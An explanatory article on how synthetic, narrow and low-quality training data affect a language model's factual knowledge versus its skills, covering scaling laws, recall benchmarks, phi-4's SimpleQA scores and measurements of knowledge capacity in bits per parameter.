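# Data quality versus data quantity in language model training: how synthetic and narrow data affect knowledge and skill

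## What counts as knowledge, skill and data quality

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and it learned most of what it can do from text. Its developers have to decide how much text to use and what kind. Choosing the kind has become harder since about 2023, because models and other programs now generate a good part of the training text. This text is called synthetic data, and text written by people is called organic data. A common worry is that training on synthetic, narrow or error-filled text damages a model. Yet developers keep adding such text because it seems to make models better at mathematics and programming. Both views can be right if a model can gain one kind of ability while losing another.

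The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, got better at mathematics but worse at recalling facts between the two most recent generations. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newest 32-billion-parameter model scored 96.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, up from 49.2 for the previous model of the same size. On PopQA, which asks short factual questions about particular people, places and works, the score fell from 37.2 to 30.9. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show the cause.

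### Tokens, parameters and loss

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store whatever the model retains from its training text.

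At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty about the right token gives zero. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. This takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the size of the model can train it on only half as many tokens.

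How to split the budget was the great question of the early scaling laws, which are formulas that predict loss from size. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as a power of model size, of data and of computation. Their formulas favoured big models: with ten times the computation, make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and disagreed. Model and data, they concluded, should grow in equal proportion. One of their three methods was to fit the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens to

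L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and the other two terms are the price of having too few parameters and too few tokens. As a test they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times larger that had used about the same computation on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though developers now go far past it, because a small model is cheaper to run. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter.

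Every token counts equally in D, whether it comes from a physics textbook or a page of advertisements. Hoffmann and colleagues expected further progress to depend on large, high-quality datasets, and from 2023 the phi models, small Microsoft models trained heavily on synthetic textbooks, shifted attention from more data to better data. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds quality to the formula by replacing the last term with B/(D^β Q^γ), where Q is a single number for data quality. This is convenient for forecasting loss but less useful for predicting what a model will gain or lose from a particular batch of text, because a single Q, like an average loss, combines things that can change independently.

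### The stages of training

Developers usually train a model in stages. The first and by far the longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. Mid-training comes next. Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for mid-training. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term "mid-training" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and usage still varies. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) give a working definition of it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than what comes after, that mixes more specialised data, such as code and mathematics, with some of the general text. With no general text in the mix, they call it continued pretraining.

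In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on chosen example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead produces its own complete answers, called rollouts. A program, a person or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer.

Synthetic data enters at each of these stages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists the pretraining sources for Soofi S, an open German and English model trained on about 27 trillion tokens. They include ordinary web pages, web pages rephrased by a model (so the facts come from the original), questions and answers drawn from web pages, machine translations, rewritten computer programs, and text already in the format of fine-tuning examples. Mid-training can use less synthetic data.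 *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a 500-billion-token NVIDIA mixture that consists mostly of real software projects and their revision histories. Only a tenth is obviously synthetic, namely recordings of AI agents working on programming and other tasks. A fifth is replay, which is text reused from the pretraining collection. The same paper describes fine-tuning data as mostly synthetic.

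Reinforcement learning is the extreme case of training on synthetic data, since the model learns from its own rollouts. People may still write the problems, but the model writes the answers. Data generated by the current version of the model being trained are called on-policy.

The boundaries between training stages are not sharp, and some developers don't use separate stages, so a stage's name is not a reliable guide to the kind of text in it. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a team that started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles and had models turn them into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. The team then trained on this text in one stage, with no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards.

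### Knowledge and skill

Suppose a model trains on a thousand multiplication exercises, each with different numbers. All of them follow one rule, and a model that has learned the rule can multiply numbers that weren't in its training data. A model trained on the birthdays of a thousand people may learn all of them and still be no closer to knowing yours, because there is no rule to learn. Your birthday has to be in the training data, and the model has to store it.

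Knowledge here means facts that cannot be worked out from other facts. A skill is a procedure that applies to many cases, such as long division or finding the bug in a program. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make nearly the same distinction between "arbitrary" facts and systematic ones such as arithmetic. This distinction helps explain the errors models make. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got a different wrong date each time. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

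Knowledge and skill also differ in how low the loss can go on examples the model hasn't seen. For a birthday the model has never seen, the best prediction is to give each of 365 dates an equal chance. The loss is then about 5.9 nats, however many other birthdays the model has seen. The loss on the answer to a new multiplication exercise can in principle fall to nearly zero.

Experiments support treating knowledge and skill separately. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine computing budgets to find the best model size for factual questions and for code, both of which they call skills. Compared with the best size for predicting general text, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on fewer tokens, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more. Part of this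 difference arose because the training text held far more factual material than code, about 58% against 20%. When they raised the share of code, the best model for code became larger, but at equal shares factual questions still needed more parameters. They guess that facts are harder to compress. They tested different shares only at their smallest budget, so this result is weaker evidence about large models.

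Most real tasks need both knowledge and skill. Someone repairing a program needs skill to trace the error, but also needs to know a library function's name and the order of its arguments, which nobody can deduce. Some items could count as either. A model may have stored the product of 7 and 8 or may calculate it, and it may have stored a person's age or may work it out from a date of birth. Tests are ambiguous in the same way, so Roberts and colleagues had to go through the parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and remove those that a model could answer without prior knowledge of the subject.

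### What "low quality" can mean

Researchers do not agree on how to define data quality. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, notes that most studies use the term to mean correctness or cleanness, and that some include variety while others treat it separately. Many developers have relied on a small classifier that gives each document one score. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, object that a single score mixes several properties together, and they label documents on 18 separate properties instead. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) uses 11 properties.

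Five data faults affect knowledge and skill most. Any of them can occur alone, as the examples in the table show.

| Fault | A text with this fault and none of the others |
|---|---|
| False statements | A wide-ranging encyclopedia in which one date in ten is wrong |
| Few facts per token | Long, varied conversations about all sorts of subjects in which people seldom mention a name, date or figure |
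| Little variety | Accurate short biographies of people from every field, all in the same sentence pattern |
| Narrow subject matter | A large library of accurate chemistry books in many styles |
| Exact repetition | A good encyclopedia, shown to the model forty times |

The multiplication exercises have three of these faults. They contain almost no facts, they all look alike, and they cover one subject. But every line is true and no line repeats another. People may therefore agree about everything in the file and still disagree about whether it is high-quality data.

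Little variety and exact repetition are the easiest to confuse. Wu distinguishes them because a collection can lack meaningful variation without containing duplicates. Repetition can come from the text itself or from how it is used in training. Web collections contain copies (Wu cites estimates that 3 to 14% of tokens recur in nearly identical form), but a developer can also choose to train on the same documents several times. Droste and colleagues left out the large middle tier of English web text and went through their best German web text 8.4 times during the first phase, accepting repetition in exchange for text that scored better in other respects.

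The table leaves out whether a text is synthetic because that describes the text's origin rather than its quality. A model's rewrite of an encyclopedia article can be accurate, varied and full of facts. But some faults are more likely in synthetic text. *It's All Training* points to unchecked errors and to a loss of variety when models train on the output of other models.

### Five ways added data could do harm

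A claim that synthetic or narrow data damaged a model's knowledge could refer to any of five processes, and more than one may be happening at once.

The added text may simply displace something useful. If a developer can train on only a trillion tokens and uses 300 billion of them for generated exercises, 700 billion are left for everything else. Even if the exercises themselves are harmless, the model loses what it would have learned from the text they replaced, such as encyclopedia pages. This harm would disappear if the developer could add the exercises on top of the full trillion tokens.

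If the model reads every page it would have read without the added text but remembers less, the added text slows the learning of facts. The model learns less from each exposure, meaning each appearance of a fact in whatever wording, perhaps because the two kinds of text compete for the same parameters, or because an update from one partly reverses an update from the other.

A model may also successfully learn errors in its training text. If the added text gives the wrong year for a treaty, the model may learn that year. This problem arises only with text that contains falsehoods.

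A model has forgotten something only if it could do it before further training and can do it less well, or not at all, afterwards. Liu and colleagues measure forgetting as the increase in loss, after the later training stage, on text like that used in pretraining.

Lastly, a fact may still be in the parameters but become harder to retrieve. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, explain why this could happen even without forgetting. Web forums read very differently from a chat with an assistant, so a model that has seen a fact only in forums may give it a low probability in a chat. Training that changes the style of a model's answers could also make it harder to retrieve facts the model used to give readily. Rewording the question or adding a hint might then recover the fact, which would not work if the model had never stored it.

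All five would lower the score on a factual quiz, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish them. They also need different remedies. A larger token budget would fix displacement but not false dates, and checking every date would not help a model that had already stored the right ones but could no longer produce them when asked.

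## Measuring whether added data did harm

Someone who suspects that a batch of training text harmed a model should start by testing recall and skill separately, because one can rise while the other falls.

### Tests of recall and tests of skill

In a test of recall, the model has no documents or search engine, so it must answer from its parameters. Experiments on training data mostly use four such tests. TriviaQA contains questions written by quiz enthusiasts, and Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google. PopQA fills templates from a database of facts (what is this person's occupation, who directed this film), and many of the people and films are obscure. SimpleQA is harder still. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes building it from short questions that have a single indisputable answer and were chosen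 to be difficult for GPT-4. One question is how many votes separated Freeman Freeman-Thomas from George Sandys in the Bodmin by-election of 1906.

The choice of test affects how much harm an experimenter can detect. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions. The model correctly answered 64% of TriviaQA, 30% of Natural Questions, 24% of PopQA and 5% of SimpleQA. If new data made such a model forget only its rarer facts, its TriviaQA score might barely change, and its SimpleQA score could fall by only about 5 percentage points.

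In tests of skill, the question contains most of the information needed to answer it. GSM8K consists of school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and MATH consists of competition problems. HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write short Python functions, which a program then runs to check that they work. These tests are too easy for the best current models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of a company that tests models, lists a 500-problem version of MATH among its legacy evaluations. Experiments on training data still use these tests because the models they train are usually small.

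It is hard to keep skill out of a recall test entirely. A model could answer the Bodmin question by recalling two vote counts and subtracting. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tries to limit this in its set of 1,400 questions, which span seven grades of obscurity. It excludes questions whose answers follow from a rule, such as arithmetic on years. For questions about a computer scientist, the model must name both the person's field and something checkable, such as the title of a paper, because it could guess the field by luck.

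MMLU tests both recall and reasoning. Some questions need a remembered fact, others a calculation, and a model that reasons well can sometimes rule out three of the four options without knowing the subject. A model's MMLU score can therefore rise while its recall falls. Li points out that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, yet newer open models do not recall measurably more rare facts for their size than older ones. One remedy is to score knowledge and reasoning questions separately. This is possible with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very difficult questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, that Artificial Analysis (2026) added to its main index in October.

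Averaging several benchmarks can also hide a loss of knowledge. In one of the mixture experiments for phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, a trial mixture tied with the final one on the average of eight benchmarks. The trial mixture was 6.9 points better on TriviaQA and worse on five of the other seven. Only TriviaQA was a straightforward recall test, so recall made up just one-eighth of the average. Small tests also add noise. The trial mixture scored 4.3 points lower on HumanEval, a difference of about seven problems out of 164.

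### Four outcomes behind a missed question

A model may miss a question because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but rarely produces it. In either case, it may decline to answer or give a false answer. Plain accuracy counts all of these as misses, although whoever chooses the training data should respond to them differently.

Declined answers are easy to tell from false ones if graders record them separately. Graders of SimpleQA mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, also cover hedging. A response that expresses doubt but settles on the right answer counts as correct, while a list of candidates with no choice among them counts as not attempted. Training that makes a model more cautious can therefore change its score without changing what it knows.

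Finding out whether the model stored the fact takes more work. A common method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and see whether the right answer ever appears. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

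pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose two models each score 10% on a quiz when they get one attempt per question. Model A always answers a tenth of the questions correctly and never gets the rest. Model B has a 10% chance on every question. With 32 attempts, model A still scores 10%, but model B scores 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%. Model B's problem is producing facts, while model A appears to lack most of them. (The formula applies to each question separately, and the quiz score is the average of the results. Putting model A's average of 10% into the formula would give 97% for it too.)

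The effect of a batch of new data can be measured by comparing models trained with and without it. If the new data lowers the score at one attempt but doesn't change pass@128, the facts are probably still in the parameters. If both scores fall, the model more likely failed to store the facts or has forgotten them.

Pass@k can mislead in both directions. If a fact has a 1-in-200 chance of appearing in each attempt, it will be missing from all 128 attempts more than half the time, so 128 failures don't prove that the model lacks it. Yang and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning on other facts, their models correctly answered 6 to 13% of the Natural Questions items they had failed in all 128 earlier attempts.

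Guessing causes the opposite error. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday and picks dates at random will hit the right one at least once in 256 attempts about half the time. To address this sort of problem, Yang and colleagues excluded training questions answered correctly only once or twice in 128 attempts from part of their analysis. It also helps to use questions with a great many possible answers and to give less weight to a score that appears only at very large k.

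### Why phi-4 scored below phi-3 on SimpleQA

In December 2024, Abdin and colleagues reported that phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA and 80.4 on MATH, compared with 7.6 and 44.6 for phi-3, its predecessor of the same size. Phi-4 had trained on a larger share of synthetic text, but these scores do not by themselves show that synthetic data improved skill at the expense of knowledge, because the SimpleQA figures are not percentages of correct answers.

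They are F-scores. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for false answers, gives the definition: the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of attempted questions that it got right. If a model attempts A% of the questions and gets C% of all questions right, this works out as

F = 200C / (100 + A)

A model can get an F-score of 3.0 by answering every question and getting 3% right, or by answering only about 1.5% of the questions, all correctly, and declining the rest. The difference matters to someone relying on the model, because the first model answers 97% of the questions wrong.

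The appendix to the phi-4 report describes how the developers trained the model to decline questions it could not answer correctly, which it almost never did before. They ran phi-4 several times on each of a set of trivia questions from TriviaQA and elsewhere. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answer to questions it usually got right and on a refusal for those it usually got wrong. They also had GPT-4o turn real questions into unanswerable ones, for example by asking when an unknown person crossed the Atlantic, and trained phi-4 to decline those. A later stage used pairs of responses, ranking a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer.

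Abdin and colleagues argue that the F-score penalises models for declining to answer. In their example, a model at first gets 6% of questions right and 94% wrong, then changes to get 3% right, get 3% wrong and decline the rest. Most users would prefer the more cautious version, but the F-score falls from 6 to about 5.7.

That example explains the direction of the change better than its size, because the score drops by only about a third of a point. Before post-training, meaning everything after pretraining and mid-training, phi-4 scored higher than Qwen 2.5, a competing model of the same size, which scored 5.4. It scored 3.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 3.0 when finished. So post-training accounts for at least 2.4 of the 4.6 points between phi-4 and phi-3, and possibly all of them. It also reduced the number of correct answers from more than 5% to at most 3%, since a model that attempts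 nearly every question has an F-score close to its percentage correct.

Abdin and colleagues attribute part of such a loss to the model no longer making lucky guesses. That is plausible, but their method probably hid some real knowledge too, because fine-tuning taught phi-4 to decline questions it usually got wrong, including those it got right one time in five.

TriviaQA gives a cleaner comparison, because the developers ran it before post-training and showed the model an example of the kind of answer expected. Phi-4 scored 0.7 points below phi-3 on TriviaQA, and 1.5 points below after further training on longer texts. On MATH, it scored more than 8 points above phi-3 at both stages. The TriviaQA results suggest a small loss of recall from pretraining, at least for facts common enough to appear in a pub quiz. The loss on obscure facts could be larger, but the fall from 7.6 to 3.0 on SimpleQA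 does not measure it.

### Recall scores in late 2026

The SimpleQA scores from 2024 are of little use for judging current models. A more recent test reports correct, false and declined answers in a way that avoids the confusion over phi-4. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software engineering. The version in use since October 2026 has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools. Correct answers raise the test's net score, false ones lower it, and refusals do neither. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, argued at its launch that grading without a penalty for errors encourages models to attempt every question. At that time, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

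In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and declined or only partly answered about 9%. When Fable 5.2 did not give the right answer, it therefore gave a wrong one more than half the time. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, that rate is 4%.

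A low rate of false answers does not show that a model knows many facts. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, but with 1.7 billion parameters it is far too small to store nearly as many facts as the leaders. Scores from the earlier version of the test are not comparable with current ones, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell for that reason alone.

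### Making a fair comparison

Even good tests can't show whether added data did harm if the models differ in more than that data. The token budget is the most common source of such differences. Suppose a laboratory has 100 billion tokens of organic text and 30 billion tokens of generated mathematics exercises. One team keeps the budget at 100 billion tokens, so the exercises replace some of the organic text. Another team adds the exercises to all of the organic text. The scores below are made up.

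| Training run (invented) | Organic tokens | Exercise tokens | Recall score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 billion | none | 40 | 20 |
| Exercises replace organic text | 70 billion | 30 billion | 35 | 32 |
| Exercises added on top | 100 billion | 30 billion | 40 | 33 |
| Less organic text, no exercises | 70 billion | none | 35 | 17 |

The team that replaced text with exercises reports that the exercises lowered recall by five points, while the team that added exercises reports no harm. Both describe their own experiments correctly, and the last row explains why they disagree. A model trained on 70 billion organic tokens and no exercises also scores 35, so the entire loss came from the missing text. If that model had scored 38, the missing text would account for two of the five points and the exercises for the other three.

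The longer run used 30% more computation, and training on fresh organic text with the same computation might have raised recall above 40. The replacement run is the relevant one for a developer with a fixed amount of computation. For a fair comparison, researchers should hold the number of training tokens constant, or state that they didn't, and identify any text they removed, because removing encyclopedia pages will reduce a model's factual knowledge more than removing advertisements.

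Results can also depend on model size. A small model may lack the capacity to store facts that a larger one stores easily, so harm at 1 billion parameters might not appear at 30 billion. Abdin and colleagues found that data mixtures ranked similarly on their 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, as long as the mixtures were different enough, but this comparison covers only a doubling in size.

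The timing of the evaluation also matters. The phi-4 developers saw the gap between their chosen mixture and more heavily synthetic ones largely close during post-training, so a test before that stage would have overstated the difference in the finished models. Testing only after post-training can understate what a model knows, because the model may decline to answer. Li estimates that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of recall in heavily safety-tuned models. Testing at both points addresses these problems, but a freshly pretrained model follows instructions poorly and needs examples in the prompt. The phi-4 team used one example for TriviaQA and eight for GSM8K.

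The last control is a check for test questions in the training data. Developers usually search for runs of words that appear in both. For phi-4, they removed a text if it shared a run of 13 words with a test question, ignoring some stock phrases, or if it shared many runs of seven words. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that such searches miss rephrased questions, a particular concern with synthetic data because much of it is made by rephrasing existing text. They therefore also tested phi-4 on mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after they had collected all their training data. It outscored much larger models, which makes it unlikely that its MATH result came from having seen the questions.

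Fresh problems are harder to create for tests of recall, because the fact has to be in the training data but the test question should not be. One option is to keep some questions private. When Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions across 86 models in October 2026, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public ones, so publishing the questions had given the models no visible advantage.

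## How many facts a model learns, and what other data takes away

A recall test measures the share of its questions that a model can answer, not how much the model has stored. Nobody knows how much information a set of trivia questions contains, or how often each answer appeared in the training text, so researchers who want to know both have to make up the facts themselves.

### Counting stored facts in bits

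*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used biographies of invented people. For each name, a program picked a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random from fixed lists. Each fact is a triple of name, attribute and value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 2 October 1996). The program turned each person's triples into a short English biography. It had 50 wordings for each sentence and shuffled the sentences, so a model rarely trained on the same paragraph twice.

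Random choices make the information easy to count. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one city out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. The birth date takes 16.0 bits, the university 8.2, the employer 8.0, the field of study 6.6 and the choice of pronoun 1. That makes 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

The loss on the words that give these details reveals how much of the information a trained model holds. A model that knows nothing about someone's birth city gives each of the 200 cities a probability of 1/200, and it has stored none of the 7.6 bits. If it has narrowed the choice to two equally likely cities, it has stored 6.6 of them. Let ℓ be the loss in nats, added up over the words of a biography that carry facts and averaged over N people. The model has then stored about

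N × (47.6 − ℓ / ln 2)

bits about their attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li added a similar term for the names and divided the total by the number of parameters. The highest value that a type of model reaches, however many people the data contain, is its knowledge capacity.

They trained models of the GPT-2 design, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, capacity peaked at slightly more than 2 bits per parameter in both deep and shallow networks, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models learned nearly everything when the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. After only 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

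An exposure is one appearance of a fact during training, so a single pass through the data can contain many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through a large web crawl might include the capital of the United States a million times and the birthplace of a minor footballer twice. The two capacity figures are therefore best read as points on a curve of capacity against exposures, and many obscure facts in real training text must get far fewer exposures than the lower figure assumes.

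The models could also use the facts they had stored. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer most questions about the other half, provided the biographies had varied in wording. Models built like the later open designs LLaMA and Mistral also reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, but after 100 exposures GPT-2 could store 1.3 times as much as they could. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 left capacity almost unchanged, but rounding them to 4 reduced it by more than half.

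Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the number of facts they can store could depend on their total parameters or only on the active ones. In the biography experiments, a model that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time had a capacity per parameter, counting all of them, only 1.3 times lower than a dense model's. Li found a similar pattern in real models, where total parameters predict recall of obscure facts better than active parameters do.

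### Why another study found 3.6 bits

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the capacity of similar models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The training data consisted of sequences of 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained no facts or sentences. Each token holds 11 bits, so each sequence holds 704.

Researchers used compression to measure how much a model had memorised. A standard coding method can use the model's predictions to write a sequence in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount memorised. When they enlarged the dataset, the total number of bits saved rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

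This method gives credit for every token of an arbitrary string, and the model only has to reproduce the tokens in their original order. A model that trains on biographies also has to learn English sentences, keep track of whom each sentence is about, and give the right value after any of 50 wordings, but only the names and values count towards its score. So 3.6 bits is closer to raw storage, and 2 bits is closer to what a model can hold as facts in ordinary prose. Each of these differences would lower the biography figure, but nobody has shown that they account for the whole gap.

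Repetition mattered with random strings too. Morris and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training, so a larger dataset meant fewer exposures to each sequence. The largest dataset for a model with about 8 million parameters had 8 million sequences, each seen roughly 250 times. The model stored only a little over half as many bits from it as from smaller datasets, and the researchers expected the total to keep rising with more training. Increasing the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

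A later measurement also gives the lower figure, but the researchers conclude from it that language models may be able to hold substantially more than earlier estimates suggest. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) gave every entity its own token and looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn a set of random triples without a mistake in up to 40,000 exposures. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of that number.

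That conclusion depends on leaving out the embedding table, the part of a model that holds a row of numbers for each token. With a new token for every entity, the table grew from 25% of all parameters to 99%. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, their six largest datasets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. In another test, they shrank the vocabulary while keeping the number of facts fixed, and the smallest workable width rose from 6 to about 45, so the table had evidently stored much of the information. Two bits per parameter, counting all parameters, remains the sensible figure for deciding how large a model to train.

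### What junk data does

All these models were trained only on the facts that the researchers wanted them to learn. To test the effect of adding other text, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which useful biographies made up one eighth of the tokens. The rest were junk biographies, which had the same format but described people from a separate pool of 100 million. They trained the models eight times as long so that each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models' capacity for useful facts fell by as much as a factor of 20.

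More exposures repaired most of the damage. The last column of the table shows the amount models stored without junk, 1 bit per parameter, divided by each loss.

| Exposures to each useful fact, with varied junk | Loss compared with 100 exposures and no junk | Useful bits per parameter (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 0.05 |
| 300 | 3-fold | 0.33 |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | 0.77 |

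The 1.3-fold loss in the last row is for a model trained with junk and 1,000 exposures, relative to one trained without junk and only 100 exposures. Without junk, 1,000 exposures give 2 bits per parameter, so the loss at an equal number of exposures is about 2.6-fold. Reducing the loss by adding exposures also required much more training, as the runs with junk and 1,000 exposures took 80 times as much as those without junk and 100 exposures.

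The researchers then kept the junk's share at seven eighths but drew it from only 1,000 people, so the model read the same details many times in different words. Capacity for the useful facts did not fall at all. The same volume of junk had greatly reduced it in the earlier case because that junk contained many more distinct facts.

The varied junk did not fill up the model. With 200,000 useful people, 100 exposures to each make 20 million useful biographies, alongside 140 million junk ones. The junk biographies cover 100 million people, so each person appears an average of 1.4 times. (Allen-Zhu and Li give 0.2, which seems to leave out the factor of seven between junk and useful biographies.) A model learns next to nothing about a random person from one or two short biographies, and the researchers describe what it learned from the junk as negligible. The model also still had room for the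 useful facts, because it learned them after more exposures.

The junk therefore slowed learning, plausibly because each junk biography pushed the parameters towards facts that would not appear again and partly undid the last useful update. A model trained repeatedly on biographies of the same 1,000 people soon predicts their details correctly, and those biographies then barely change its parameters. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but did not test it.

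### Labelling the source

A small change to the text removed most of the harm. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the reduction in stored knowledge at 100 exposures shrank from 20-fold to 2-fold. At 300 exposures, the model trained with labels and junk stored as much as a model trained with 100 exposures and no junk. The token only made the two kinds of biography distinguishable from the start, and the model learned to favor the useful ones without being told that they were worth learning. Allen-Zhu and Li propose labeling web text in the same way, by putting the name of the site, such as wikipedia.org, in front of each page.

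Others have tried versions of this on real web pages. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting the site name before each document for the first 90% of training, then using plain documents for the last 10% so that the finished model also works well on text without a label. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for a page's quality or topic made no noticeable difference.

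*Beyond URLs* (2025) qualifies that last result. Fine-grained labels for quality and subject did speed up training, but coarse ones still didn't, and combining two helpful labels brought no further gain. These experiments support labelling as an easy way to train faster on mixed web text. However, they measure averages over general tasks, so they don't establish that the gain came from better storage of facts. The 40% saving is also much smaller than the change from a 20-fold loss to a 2-fold one.

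### The same figures for a 7-billion-parameter model

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters, a size people actually use, could hold 14 billion bits. At 47.6 bits per biography, that is about 294 million biographies.

| Training condition | Bits per parameter | Biographies stored by a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 294 million |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 147 million |
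| 100 exposures, seven eighths varied junk | 0.05 | 7 million |

This calculation is an extrapolation, because the largest models in the main experiments had about 500 million parameters, one fourteenth as many. It also uses the worst loss that Allen-Zhu and Li report, 20-fold, and ignores the bits that the names take up.

The first row describes a limit that would be hard to reach in real training. A biography of this kind is about 75 tokens long, so 1,000 exposures to each of 294 million biographies would take about 22 trillion tokens. Soofi S was trained on 27 trillion tokens in total, so a similar training run would have little room for other data. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they put at 20.5 billion words. If they are roughly right, a model of this size that fails to recall a fact from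 an encyclopedia has more likely had too few effective exposures to it than run out of capacity.

### Sources that a model ignores

In the junk experiment, longer training made up for most of the loss. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, describe conditions in which longer training hardly helps. They too invented biographies, but mixed them with educational web pages instead of other biographies. They trained models with the open Pythia design and asked them to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", counting only exact answers as correct.

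Their clearest series of experiments used models with 70 million parameters, 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens. They varied only the share of tokens that came from biographies, and averaged three runs at each setting.

| Biographies' share of the tokens | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% or 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

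Doubling the share of biographies from 10% to 20% did not improve accuracy, but raising it from 25% to 45% increased the model's correct answers from almost none to more than half. A larger model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Model size also had a threshold. At a fixed share, small models learned almost none of the biographies, but accuracy quickly climbed above 60% beyond a certain size. That size was smaller when the share was larger.

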